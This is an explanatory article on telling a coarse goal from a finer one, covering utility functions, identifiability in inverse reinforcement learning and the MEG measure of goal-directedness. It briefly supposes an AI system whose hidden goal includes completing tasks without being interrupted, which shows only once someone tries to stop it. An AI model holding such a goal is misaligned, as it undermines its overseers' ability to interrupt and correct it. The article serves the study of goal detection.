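# Telling a goal from a more finely specified version of it

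## What is the difference between a goal and a finer version of it?

A goal is a condition on outcomes that an agent acts to bring about. People attribute goals to one another, to animals and to artificial intelligence (AI) systems because knowing an agent's goal helps to explain what it has done and predict what it will do. Most goals have coarser and finer versions. A tennis player who wins 6–2, 6–1 in fifty minutes may simply have wanted to win, or she may have wanted to win by at least six games or in under an hour. The match fits all three goals, so a spectator who saw nothing else could not tell which one she had.

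The same doubt arises over a mouse that runs to a piece of cheese. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask how anyone could know whether the mouse wants cheese, mozzarella or one brand of mozzarella, and whether it wants cheese in general or only here and now. They call the difficulty of telling such goals apart a demarcation problem. Their paper criticizes methods said to detect or measure the goals of AI systems.

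### Goals, utility functions and policies

In AI planning, where programs work out sequences of actions in advance, a goal divides the possible outcomes into those that satisfy it and those that do not. Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, asked what it means to say that an agent has a goal, which they write γ. In the most direct answer, there are just two outcomes, γ and its opposite ¬γ, and the agent prefers γ. A utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent wants more, then needs only two values, and any two will do as long as u(γ) > u(¬γ).

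Wellman and Doyle found this reading inadequate, and one of their reasons also applies to the tennis match. A hungry monkey can satisfy the goal of having bananas sooner or later, with good bananas or bad ones, with or without slipping on a peel. The monkey is unlikely to be indifferent among these outcomes, and it may prefer some outcomes without bananas to some with them. So γ is a set of outcomes, and an agent can prefer some outcomes in the set to others. When we attribute a finer goal to an agent, we make a claim about those preferences.

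Their own proposal is that γ counts as a goal if the agent never prefers ¬γ to γ when everything else stays equal. They illustrate an odd consequence of this definition with a person who likes to wear a raincoat in the rain and dislikes wearing one in the dry. If the description of outcomes lists "raincoat on" and "out in the rain" as separate facts, wearing a raincoat is not a goal, because the preference reverses with the weather. Suppose the description instead replaces "out in the rain" with "dry with a coat" and "dry without a coat". Putting the coat on or taking it off in the dry then changes those entries, so all else stays equal only when the comparison is between wet outcomes. Wearing a raincoat becomes a goal, even though the person's preferences are the same. An agent's goals, on this definition, therefore depend partly on which features the description includes. If it omits the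 length of a match, for example, it cannot express the goal of winning quickly.

On the two-valued reading, a plan's utility is U₁ if the goal G holds at the end and U₀ if it does not. The plan's expected utility is then U₀ + (U₁ − U₀) × P(G | plan), so the best plan is the one that makes the goal most probable. Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, report that two-valued functions are the only ones for which this always holds. A player who only maximises her chance of winning gains no utility from a wide margin. If she cares about the margin, her utility function needs more than two values, or she has to draw the line between success and failure somewhere else.

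A utility function describes what an agent wants, and a policy specifies which action the agent takes in each situation, or with what probability. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) describes a mouse in the middle of a small grid, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or its right. Under one policy, the mouse moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8. If the utility function gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 otherwise, this policy has an expected utility of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If all the cheese in the grid is mozzarella and the utility function gives +1 only for mozzarella and −1 otherwise, the policy's expected utility is still 0.6.

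Doubling every utility and adding three doesn't change an agent's preferences or choices, so the numbers mean nothing by themselves. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, use this to separate a goal's form from its meaning, which they take to be an ordering of policies from better to worse. Someone who resolves to eat out less and someone who resolves to cook at home more have roughly the same goal in different words. A finer goal is more than a rewording because it ranks at least some pairs of outcomes differently.

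"Goal" can mean a state that an agent tries to reach, such as eating an ice cream, or a measure of success, such as the reward signal that scores the experience. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, the designers choose the measure, and the program learns which states to aim for. A target state gets finer when fewer outcomes satisfy it, while a measure gets finer when it gives different scores to outcomes that it used to score alike. The two need not be equally detailed. A program that gets one point for every win, whatever the margin, may learn to aim for wide margins if wide margins and wins went together throughout its training.

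### One more proposition

Rajcic and Søgaard put the demarcation problem in terms of propositions. Suppose propositions p₁ to pₙ describe one goal, and p₁ to pₙ₊₁ describe another. For the tennis player, p₁ might be "she wins" and p₂ "the match lasts under an hour". Every outcome that makes the longer list true also makes the shorter list true. The reverse is false if some outcome satisfies p₁ to pₙ but not pₙ₊₁, such as a three-hour win. The shorter list describes the coarser goal, and the longer list describes the finer one.

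The list of candidate goals can keep growing. Suppose ten yes-or-no facts about a match, besides its result, might matter to a player. For each fact, a goal can require that it be as it was on the day or leave it open, so a single victory satisfies 2¹⁰ = 1,024 goals that include winning. Most of them are silly, but we need information from outside the match to judge that.

Under Wellman and Doyle's definition, a player can have the goal of winning by six games without having the goal of winning, because an agent can have the goal of bringing about two things together without having either as a goal in its own right. For example, a player who has bet her savings on a six-game margin may value a narrow win no more than a defeat. Every outcome that satisfies the finer goal also satisfies the coarser one, but this leaves open how much the agent values an outcome that satisfies only the coarser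 goal.

Researchers look for goals in two ways, and Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the problem affects both. One is behavioural detection, which infers a goal from what a system does. MacDermott and colleagues, for example, calculate how much better an observer can predict a policy by assuming it pursues a given utility function than by assuming it chooses at random. Somebody has to supply that function, or at least a class of candidates, in terms people understand, and in doing so has to choose between cheese and mozzarella.

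Mechanistic detection infers a goal from a system's internal states, such as the weights of a neural network (the numbers that training adjusts) or its activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input). The usual instrument is a probe, a small classifier that learns from labelled examples to detect a property from those states. Rajcic and Søgaard use Xu and Rivera's *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) as their example. They object that such work replaces a definition of the goal with a sample of systems that supposedly have one, in the hope that the probe will generalise. Without exact criteria for being directed at a goal, nobody can properly check whether it has. The tennis problem also arises here. If every cheese-seeking network in the sample learned on mozzarella, the labels "seeks cheese" and "seeks mozzarella" fit the sample equally well, so the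 probe can't reveal whether the researcher chose the wrong one.

This objection doesn't quite fit Xu and Rivera's classifiers. They separated versions of a language model trained with a signal on one randomly chosen token (a word or piece of a word) in each text from versions trained with a signal on every token. The labels indicated how sparse the signal was, not a particular goal, so the classifiers could neither confuse cheese with mozzarella nor tell them apart. The objection is stronger against a probe for a specific goal. Rajcic and Søgaard support it with a small experiment on network weights, and also conclude that goal-directedness has no objective measure.

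Later work has begun to combine behavioural measures with probes. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared a language model's moves through a grid with the best possible moves, and trained probes to recover the target square's position from the model's activations. They cite Rajcic and Søgaard's point about coarse goals as a weakness of behavioural measures, but the original objection covered probes too.

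### How a goal can be finer

The simplest way to make a goal finer is to add a condition. Abel and Ho compare a runner who wants to run the Boston marathon with one who wants to run it without getting injured. Both go on practice runs, but the second lengthens them gradually. An added condition can change the whole course of action. Abel and Ho show this with a rat whose best path to a big cheese and a small blue one bends to one side, and whose best path to the big cheese and a small pink one bends to the other. Averaging the two paths may send the rat straight to the big cheese, missing both small ones. To collect all three, it has to plan for the compound goal from the start.

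Raising a threshold also makes a goal finer. Winning by six games is finer than winning by three, which is finer than just winning. Wellman and Doyle define such goals as the set of outcomes in which some quantity meets or exceeds a given value, and raising the value shrinks the set. Thresholds can also combine with degrees of success. Haddawy and Hanks describe a delivery in which three tons of rock are better than two and anything under two tons is useless. An agent with that preference and an agent that merely needs two tons would both count less than two tons as failure, but only the first has a reason to go back for a third.

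Adding a time limit to a goal requires a description of outcomes that includes when things happen. Classical planning evaluates a plan by what is true when it ends, so it cannot distinguish a quick win in a match from a slow one. Haddawy and Hanks therefore attach utilities to whole histories, which lets them express deadlines and goals such as keeping something true from noon until midnight. Reinforcement learning has a similar difficulty. Its standard rewards depend only on the most recent state, so if the state records the score but not the time, the reward cannot depend on whether the sixtieth minute has passed. Abel and Ho describe a more general result, that rewards of this kind cannot express some ways of dividing policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones.

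The refinement that is hardest to notice is a preference that only breaks ties. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) study agents with several reward functions in strict order of priority in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. Such an agent finds the policies that do best on the first reward, then picks from those the ones that do best on the second. Their learning algorithms treat options as tied when they are within a small tolerance of each other.

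Speed as a tie-breaker is different from speed as a requirement. Suppose cautious play wins 90% of all matches and wins 30% of all matches within the hour, while attacking play wins 70% and 60% respectively. A player whose goal is to win within the hour should attack. A player who wants to win, and uses speed only as a tie-breaker, should play cautiously, because she won't give up any chance of winning to save time. She counts the same outcomes as success as someone who doesn't care about speed, but she also ranks quick wins above slow ones.

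### Substitutes and further ends

Two other relations between goals produce the same kind of uncertainty, though neither involves a coarser and a finer goal. One is substitution. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. Neither "cheese" nor "something yellow" is a finer version of the other, because some yellow things, such as lemons, are not cheese, and some cheeses, such as mozzarella, are white. The two goals coincide only where the cheese is yellow and little else is.

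An agent that achieves a finer version of a goal also achieves the coarser one. This isn't true of an agent with a different goal. A mouse that succeeds at finding something yellow, for example, may come home with a lemon instead of cheese. A finer goal can still be a problem for someone who wanted an AI system to pursue the coarser one, because the system may put the coarser goal at risk to reach the finer one, or stop pursuing the coarser goal once the finer one is out of reach.

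The other relation holds between a goal and the end it serves. The mouse may eat the cheese to satisfy its hunger or, as Rajcic and Søgaard suggest, to stop anyone else from eating it. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) gives satisfying hunger as an example of the coarse-grained goals that people typically have, with cooking as one way to reach it and acquiring ingredients as a step towards cooking. If the mouse eats because it is hungry, "eat this cheese" is a means to "stop being hungry" rather than a finer version of it, even if the cheese is always filling and every outcome that meets the first goal also meets the second. The extra detail in a finer goal is part of what the agent wants, but this mouse would lose interest in the cheese after a meal of grain.

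A model can also keep pursuing a means after it stops being useful. Arghal and colleagues found that when a locked door blocked the model's way to its target, it fetched the key in every run. When there was no door and the key was useless, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs. Someone who watched only those runs might well conclude that its goal was to collect keys.

These relations can combine. The mouse that eats because it is hungry may want to be full, or to be full before nightfall, so we can also ask how detailed this further goal is.

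A goal and a finer version of it lead to the same actions for long stretches, and the difference between them matters mainly when they don't. Early in the match, the player who wants to win and the player who wants to win within the hour may both just try to take each point. If a few games remain at the fiftieth minute, the second player starts taking risks that the first has no reason to take. Similarly, an AI system that completes its tasks may want them done, or want them done without anyone interrupting, and it would take the same steps with either goal until somebody tries to interrupt.

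## When do the two goals lead to the same behaviour?

A spectator may want to know whether a tennis player is trying just to win or to win by at least six games. A win by six or more games satisfies either goal. A narrower win satisfies only the coarser goal, but it doesn't rule out the finer one, because the player may have tried to win by six games and managed only three.

Even a defeat does not rule out either goal, since agents often fail at the goals they have. The blogger adamShimi (2020), in *Focus*, gives the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. It would consistently lose to its stronger successor, AlphaZero, but those losses would not show that it isn't playing to win. A player's results are evidence of which goal she has only when the two goals would have led her to play differently.

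### Two plans for a match

The figures below are invented for illustration. Before each of two matches, the player chooses between a steady plan and a risky one, and she knows the odds.

| | Chance of winning | Chance of winning widely |
|---|---|---|
| First match, steady plan | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| First match, risky plan | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Second match, steady plan | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Second match, risky plan | 0.6 | 0.5 |

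In the first match, the steady plan is better for both goals. It gives a 0.8 chance of winning instead of 0.6, and a 0.5 chance of a wide win instead of 0.3. Players with either goal will therefore play steadily and have the same chance of every result. A wide win is no evidence that the player wanted a wide win rather than just a win, and neither are ten wide wins in a row against similar opponents.

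In the second match, the player who wants to win still plays steadily, but the player who wants a wide win takes the risky plan, which raises her chance of a wide win from 0.2 to 0.5. A spectator who sees the plan can tell which goal the player has, and the result alone also gives some evidence. A wide win is 2.5 times as likely from the player who wants one, while a narrow win is six times as likely from the player who just wants to win (0.6 against 0.1). A defeat is twice as likely from the player who wants a wide win, so in this match losing is mild evidence of that goal.

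The second match is a separating test, a situation in which an agent with the coarser goal and an agent with the finer goal would choose differently. If both agents know the odds and choose the best option for their goal, a situation separates them for certain when no option is best for both goals. Write C for the coarser goal and F for the finer one. Because F requires C,

P(F | plan) = P(C | plan) × P(F | C, plan).

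The last term is the share of wins that are wide. The goals lead to different behaviour only if the plan that wins less often raises this share by a larger factor than it cuts the chance of winning. In the first match, the risky plan lowers the share from 62.5% to 50%, so it is worse for both players. In the second, it raises the share from 25% to 83%, a factor of 3.3, but cuts the chance of winning by a factor of only 1.3.

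Some tests can rule out one goal but not the other. Suppose the opponent is so good that a wide win is impossible. The player who wants to win still prefers the steady plan, but the player who wants only a wide win has nothing to gain from any plan. A player who stops trying therefore didn't simply want to win, while one who plays steadily may have either goal. Rajcic and Søgaard describe an extreme case, a mouse in a grid with no cheese. Every route there is equally good for finding cheese, so wandering at random looks the same as searching.

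Joe Collman, commenting on adamShimi's post, proposed a test of this kind. One agent wants to fetch Collman bananas, and another wants either to fetch him bananas or to beat him at chess. Both are placed where there are no bananas but a chess position offers checkmate in one move. The agent with the broader goal will play the move, while the other has no reason to. adamShimi replied that a system would still always score at least as high for the broader goal as for the narrower one. This needn't be true when the best plan for the narrower goal is a poor plan for the broader one, like the risky plan in the second match.

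Tests that separate the two goals can also be rare. In another comment on the post, Michele Campolo imagines a long chain of states in which an agent can step forward or return to the start. One agent gets its reward at a certain state, and another gets it at the next state. The two agents choose differently only at the first agent's rewarded state, so in a long chain their policies are almost identical. An observer who checked a few states at random would probably miss the difference, but one who followed both agents from the start would see it when the agents reached that state.

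### Conditions the agent cannot influence

Suppose the finer goal is to win with the sun out at match point. If the sun is out with probability q whatever the player does and however the match goes, then P(F | plan) = q × P(C | plan). When each goal has a utility of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the expected utilities are proportional. With q = 0.5, the steady plan has an expected utility of 0.8 under the coarser goal and 0.4 under the finer one, and the risky plan has 0.6 and 0.3. As long as q is above zero, both goals rank every plan in the same order, so no choice in that environment can distinguish them. A grid in which all the cheese is mozzarella corresponds to q = 1.

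An observer can tell the two goals apart only by changing the environment so that the agent has some influence over the extra condition. For example, a player who wanted sunshine would postpone the match until a clear day if allowed to, while a player without that preference would have no reason to wait.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a related result about inverse reinforcement learning, the family of methods that infer a reward or utility function from observed behaviour. Some environments contain a variable, such as the wind, that changes unaffected by the agent or anything else in the environment. In these environments, no number of expert agents is enough to recover the whole reward function, even if the wind differs between the experts' environments. One reason is that an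 agent that gets a bonus whenever the wind blows from the west should act exactly as it would without the bonus, because it can't change the wind.

Not knowing exactly which reward function an agent has can be harmless. In one experiment, wind pushed agents around a grid. Observing four experts, each with a different wind pattern, did not fully determine the reward function, and observing more experts added no information. But a policy trained on the recovered reward was also optimal under a new wind pattern, because the reward functions that still fitted disagreed only in ways that did not affect what an agent should do there.

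### Ties and degrees

A player who wants to win and uses the margin only to break ties plays steadily in both matches. The second match therefore distinguishes her from someone who wants only a wide win, but not from someone who doesn't care about the margin. To tell those last two players apart, the observer needs two plans with exactly the same chance of winning but different chances of a wide win. The tie-breaking player always takes the plan more likely to produce a wide win. A player who doesn't care about the margin may take either, so a single choice is weak evidence. If she picks at random, the chance that she takes the wide-win plan ten times out of ten is 1/1,024. But if she habitually attacks when nothing is at stake, she may take it every time.

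Most players probably fall somewhere between wanting any win and wanting only a wide one. Give a defeat the value 0, a wide win the value 1 and a narrow win the value v, so that v is 1 for a player who just wants to win and 0 for one who wants only a wide win. In the second match, the steady plan is worth 0.2 + 0.6v and the risky plan 0.5 + 0.1v, so the player chooses the steady plan if v is above 0.6. An observer can tell from her choice whether her v is above or below 0.6, and could narrow the range further by varying the odds, which changes the threshold.

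### What one environment leaves open

Observers often can't vary the odds, and even unlimited observation in a single environment usually leaves several reward functions that fit the agent's behaviour equally well. The reward function is then only partially identifiable. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows which reward functions remain possible for several kinds of data. It treats a data source as a function from reward functions to data, so two reward functions that produce the same data can't be told apart, however much of it the observer collects. This ambiguity matters only if the remaining reward functions lead to different answers to the observer's question.

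An agent that always takes the best action reveals the least about its reward function, because its behaviour fits every reward function that makes the same actions best. An agent that makes mistakes reveals more, provided that the observer knows the pattern of its mistakes. If it makes larger mistakes less often than smaller ones, in a known ratio, their frequencies show how much better one action is than another. Even then, two kinds of change to the reward function don't affect behaviour. Potential shaping adds reward when the agent enters a promising state and subtracts it when the agent leaves, so the changes cancel out. The other kind, which Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution, moves reward between the possible next states of an action while keeping their average reward the same. Behaviour stays the same because it depends only on that average.

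This second kind of change can turn a coarser goal into a finer one. Suppose three players all value a defeat at 0, and half of all wins are wide, whatever the player does. The first player gets a reward of 1 for any win. The second gets 2 for a wide win and 0 for a narrow one. The third, who hates humiliating people, gets −8 for a wide win and 10 for a narrow one. A win is worth 1 on average to each player, so all three behave identically. If they move to a tournament where 90% of wins are wide, the averages become 1, 1.8 and −6.2, and the third player would rather lose.

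Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the probabilities of the next states after taking an action in a given state differ between two environments, then the reward functions that perfectly fit the agent's behaviour in the first environment can give that action in that state any average reward in the second. They note that the result is this strong because they let rewards depend on the next state.

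Small changes to the environment are no safer. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where a small distance means that an agent loses little by pursuing one instead of the other. If the environment changes at all, some pairs of reward functions that fit the behaviour in the old environment are at the maximum distance of 1 in the new one. But if the environment stays the same and the agent's mistakes follow one of the standard patterns, every reward function that fits ranks all policies in the same order. Someone who only wants to predict the player in matches where half of all wins are wide therefore doesn't need to know which of the three rewards the player has.

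Asking a player to compare short stretches of behaviour, such as a narrow win and a wide one, can reveal more about their goal than watching them play. According to Skalse and colleagues, if the player makes more mistakes when the two are close in value, unlimited comparisons determine the reward of every transition that can occur. This result depends on a precise model of how people make mistakes, and Skalse and colleagues warn that real people are unlikely to match it.

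### Choosing the environments

A scientist trying to work out a mouse's goal can rebuild the maze. To see how much this helps, *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) divides the ambiguity into two parts. One part, representational unidentifiability, is mostly a matter of units. Changing the scale of rewards, like changing the scale of utilities, doesn't affect an agent's choices, so an observer loses nothing by setting the lowest reward to 0 and the highest to 1. Representational unidentifiability also includes the reward function that gives every state the same reward, which no behaviour can rule out because it makes all behaviour optimal.

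Experimental unidentifiability arises when an agent's observed behaviour fits several reward functions that would lead to different choices in other environments. For example, suppose an agent in a grid maze always takes a shortest path to a square x. It may value only x, or it may also value a square y, though less, and pass through it whenever a shortest path allows. In a second maze, with the walls moved, the agent's route shows that it does value y. In a third, it goes to y instead of x if x is at least eleven steps away and y at most four, which shows how the two values compare.

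Amin and Singh show that if the observer can freely set the odds of every transition, a small number of environments removes all the experimental ambiguity. The observer first finds the states that the agent values most and least. To find the most valued state, the observer offers the agent choices between pairs of states. One environment can include all the pairs, so each environment halves the number of candidates. A similar search finds the least valued state.

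In the next stage, the agent chooses, for each remaining state, whether to get that state for certain or gamble on getting either the best state or the worst. The observer worsens the odds if the agent takes the gamble and improves them if it refuses. Each choice halves the range of possible values for that state, and the observer can search for all the states' values at the same time. The number of environments therefore grows only in proportion to log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the error the observer will accept. With 1,024 states and an error of about a thousandth, the method needs about thirty environments, ten for each of the two searches in the first stage and ten for the gambles.

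For the tennis player, the three states are a defeat, a narrow win and a wide win. The observer lets her choose between a guaranteed narrow win and a gamble that brings a wide win with probability p and a defeat otherwise. She takes the gamble when p is above v, so ten well-chosen gambles locate v to within about a thousandth. However, the method can't distinguish a player who uses the margin only to break ties from one who doesn't care about it, because both refuse every gamble with p below 1.

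Amin and Singh call it unrealistic for an observer to influence an agent's environment so freely. The method also assumes that the observer sees what the agent would do in every state, not just in those it visits. They therefore also studied an observer who can only build walls in a ten-by-ten grid, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. When the observer used a single maze, even the best of the methods they tried misjudged some square's value by more than 5 on average. They propose choosing, at each step, the maze guaranteed to rule out the most reward functions, and prove that this needs only slightly more mazes than the best possible strategy.

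Someone who can't choose the environments may never identify the reward function. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) consider a machine that acts for a person in a series of tasks it doesn't choose. If the same task repeats, the machine learns nothing more about the person's rewards after the first demonstration, but it doesn't need to, because it can copy what the person did. Amin and colleagues show that when the tasks vary, the machine can limit its total number of serious mistakes, even if it never finds out exactly what the person wants.

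All of these methods need a list of states before they start. Amin and Singh's method finds one number for each of the d states on its list. If the list contains only "win" and "defeat", the method cannot find a number for a wide win, whatever series of environments it uses. An observer can recover the agent's goal only at the level of detail in the description. Similarly, in Wellman and Doyle's account, an agent's goals depended on which features the description included.

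Adding detail requires few extra experiments. Each further yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states but adds only one environment to the search for the best state and one to the search for the worst. The method could therefore tell apart the values of 1,024 versions of victory with about thirty environments. The hard part is thinking of the right facts and building environments in which the agent can choose between outcomes that differ in only one of them.

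If the observer overlooks something that matters to the player, such as the length of the match, "narrow win" covers both quick wins and slow ones. The method then assigns it an average value that depends on how many of each the experiments contained. An observer who repeated the gambles with a different mix would get a different v, and might suspect that the description was missing something.

### Beliefs or goals?

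In the second match, the player who just wants to win plays steadily because she knows the steady plan wins more often. If she wrongly believed that the risky plan won 85% of matches, she would take it, and so would a player who wanted a wide win and knew the true odds. A spectator who sees the risky plan can't tell whether the player wants a wide win or has misjudged the odds. The same ambiguity arises for any agent that maximises expected utility, because the value it expects from an action depends on both what it wants and what it thinks will happen.

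Rohin Shah gave a simple example in a reply to adamShimi. A person who wants to eat sweet things tries an unfamiliar fruit, which turns out to be bitter. To an observer who knows how the fruit tastes and assumes the person does too, the person seems to like bitter food.

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the agent knows how its environment works. Skalse and Abate show that, for the standard models of behaviour, even a tiny error in this assumption removes the guarantee of a correct inference. The inferred reward function may then lead to different actions from the true one, whatever the environment. This is a worst-case result, and a slightly wrong assumption will sometimes do no damage, but an observer can't assume that a small error about an agent's beliefs will cause only a small error about its goals.

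New information can help separate beliefs from goals. Abel and Ho stress that goals combine with whatever an agent learns about the world. A runner who wants to avoid injury and finds out that stretching helps will start to stretch. Similarly, the observer could show the player match records proving that the risky plan wins less often. If she chose the risky plan because she had misjudged the odds, she should change to the steady plan, but if she wanted to win by a wide margin, she has no reason to switch. This works only if she believes the records, so the observer still has to assume something about her beliefs.

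Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how far an observer can predict an AI system's choices in a new environment from its behaviour in an old one. They assume the system chooses whatever maximises expected utility according to an internal model of causes and effects. The observer knows the system's utility and has unlimited data from the old environment, where the system's beliefs about the effects of each decision are correct. The observer lacks only the system's beliefs about causes that were never tested in the old environment.

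The main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Success counts as 1 and failure as 0. In the old environment, 40% of patients had a certain level of blood pressure. Treatment A succeeded for all of these patients, and treatment B for half. The AI now has to treat patients who take a second drug that brings everyone to this level. Nobody has seen what either treatment does for the other 60% of patients when a drug changes their blood pressure.

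The data are consistent with A succeeding for 40% to 100% of all patients, and B for 20% to 80%. The AI's preference gap for A over B is the success rate it expects from A minus the rate it expects from B, which could be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. The gap for B over A could be as low as 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Since both figures are negative, the observer can't rule out either treatment. Consistent with everything it did before, the AI may believe that A works for 80% of these patients and B for 20%, or that A works for 40% and B for 80%.

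Their first theorem generalises this reasoning to cases where an outside change fixes some variable at a known value. An observer can be sure that the system won't take a certain decision only if the lowest expected utility that the data allow for some alternative is above the highest that they allow for that decision. This is more likely if the variable often had that value in the old environment. When the condition fails, there are always two internal models that fit the data but lead to different decisions.

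Data from several environments narrow the range of possible preference gaps. If the system's beliefs are only roughly correct, the range widens. In the medical example, the lower limits fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to about −0.55 and −0.88. If the observer knows that something has changed but not how, the data don't rule out any decision.

Bellot and colleagues show that even perfect knowledge of what an agent wants may not be enough to predict what it does. Their theorems take the utility as known, so they leave open whether an observer can find out what the agent wants. Their result makes a surprising choice in a new environment weak evidence of a hidden goal. If the medical AI chose treatment B for the patients on the second drug, it might care about something other than their health, or it might believe that B works better for them.

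They also consider a system that has learned to pursue a stand-in for the utility that the observer can see. Unless the observer knows how the two are related, they can't infer anything about the system's choices in the new environment from its behaviour in the old one. But if a treatment that succeeds by the observer's standard has a probability of at least 0.9 of also succeeding by the AI's, the lower limits are −0.64 for A over B and −0.82 for B over A.

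A finer goal is an easier case than an arbitrary stand-in, because a treatment that fails by the coarser standard also fails by the finer one. Suppose the AI wants patients to recover without side effects, and the observer can see only whether they recover. With the same figures, A succeeds by the AI's standard for at least 0.9 × 40% = 36% of patients, and B for at most 80%, so the lower limit on A's advantage over B rises from −0.64 to −0.44. Because this is still below zero, the observer couldn't rule out treatment B even after learning that the AI's goal was some version of recovery.

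## What do measures of goal-directedness say when the goal is made finer?

MacDermott and colleagues developed maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a score for how well a suspected goal predicts everything an agent does. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. The researchers designed MEG to measure how goal-directed a system is, not to find out which goal it has. But an observer can use it to score both the goal of getting cheese and the goal of getting mozzarella, and may be tempted to conclude that the agent has whichever goal scores higher.

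### How to calculate MEG

The calculation begins with a causal model, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. For the mouse in the middle of a grid, S is the side the cheese is on, D is the direction the mouse moves, and T is whether it gets the cheese. S affects D because the mouse sees where the cheese is, and S and D together determine T. The observer treats D as a decision and T as its target, then proposes a utility function that depends on T, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for not getting it.

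The observer now needs to know how an agent with that utility function would behave. The best policy is always to go towards the cheese, but an agent can have a goal and still make mistakes. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every expected utility the mouse could achieve, from −1 to +1. For each one, they take the most random policy that achieves it, as measured by entropy. This way, they assume nothing about the agent except how successful it is.

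For a single decision, a maximum entropy policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × the action's expected utility), where β describes how reliably the agent chooses well. At β = 0 it chooses at random, at a high β it almost always takes the best action, and at a negative β it favours the worse ones. For a series of decisions, an algorithm works backwards from the last one, so that each action's value includes what the agent can expect later.

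MEG compares the best predictor among these policies with a random guess:

MEG(π, U) = max over m of E[ Σ ( log m(d | o) − log(1/k) ) ]

Here π is the agent's actual policy and m can be any maximum entropy policy for the utility function U. At each decision, o is what the agent observes, d is the action it takes and k is the number of actions available. The sum covers all the agent's decisions, and E averages over what happens when the agent follows π. The logarithms are natural.

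Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The best predictor gives that move the same probability, which requires β = log 2. The average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's moves is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. For a random guess, the average is log ½ = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

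If all the cheese in the grid is mozzarella, the first mouse also scores 0.19 for wanting mozzarella, because goals with proportional expected utilities have the same maximum entropy policies.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying a utility function by a constant, or adding a constant to it, doesn't change MEG. This isn't true of the method they adapted from inverse reinforcement learning, which in effect fixes β at 1. For a mouse that always goes towards the cheese, doubling the utilities raises that method's average log probability from −0.13 to −0.018, so the mouse would seem more strongly directed at its goal even though only the units of utility had changed.

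They also prove that a random policy scores zero and that the score is highest when the agent follows the only optimal policy. This maximum grows with the number of decisions and available actions, so they interpret MEG as the amount of evidence that an agent is pursuing the goal instead of acting at random.

### One square or two

In an invented example, an agent has four actions, each leading to a different square. The coarser goal is to reach square 1 or square 2, and the finer goal is to reach square 1. Each goal has a utility function that gives 1 for success and 0 for failure.

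Suppose the agent always picks square 1. For the finer goal, the best predictor gives that choice a probability of 1, so the score is log 1 − log ¼ = log 4, or 1.39. For the coarser goal, even a predictor that always succeeds gives squares 1 and 2 a probability of ½ each, so the score is log ½ − log ¼ = log 2, or 0.69.

Another agent splits its choices evenly between squares 1 and 2. It also scores 0.69 for the coarser goal. For the finer goal, the best predictor assigns probability ½ to square 1 and splits the rest evenly among the other three squares, so square 2 gets only 1/6. The score is ½ log ½ + ½ log (1/6) − log ¼, or about 0.14.

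In this example, MEG depends only on how often the agent satisfies the goal, q, and how often an agent choosing at random would satisfy it, r.

MEG = q log(q/r) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − r))

If the agent always succeeds, the score is log(1/r). Making the goal finer lowers r, so the score rises as long as the agent still always succeeds. Each further yes-or-no condition that the agent controls and always happens to satisfy halves r and adds 0.69 to the score. If the agent sometimes fails at the finer goal, the score can rise or fall. For an agent that only picks square 1 or 2, the finer goal scores higher if the agent picks square 1 more than about 81% of the time.

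A score of 1.39 against 0.69 does not show that the first agent wants square 1 in particular. An agent that is indifferent between the two squares, and takes square 1 out of habit, has the same policy and so gets the same scores. The finer goal scores higher because it is harder to satisfy by accident.

The observer can also consider goals that outcomes satisfy to different degrees. If an agent picks square 1 in 80% of cases and square 2 in the rest, the coarser goal scores 0.69 and the finer one 0.67. A utility function that puts square 2 slightly below square 1, and the other squares far below both, scores about 0.89. By this measure, the agent is best described as slightly preferring square 1 to square 2, and its visits to square 2 are in effect minor mistakes.

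### Two matches in one calculation

MEG can do better when the observed situations include a separating test. Suppose a tennis player faces the two invented matches from the previous section equally often, and knows which one she is in. The steady plan is the better one throughout, except for getting a wide win in the second match. MEG then gives these scores per match:

| Player | Score for winning | Score for winning widely |
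|---|---|---|
| Wants to win: steady in both matches | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Wants a wide win: steady in the first, risky in the second | 0 | 0.69 |

The scores differ so much because the same value of β applies to both matches. If the goal is a wide win, any positive β makes the steady plan more likely in the first match and the risky plan more likely in the second, and any negative β does the opposite. So no positive or negative β fits a player who plays steadily in both matches.

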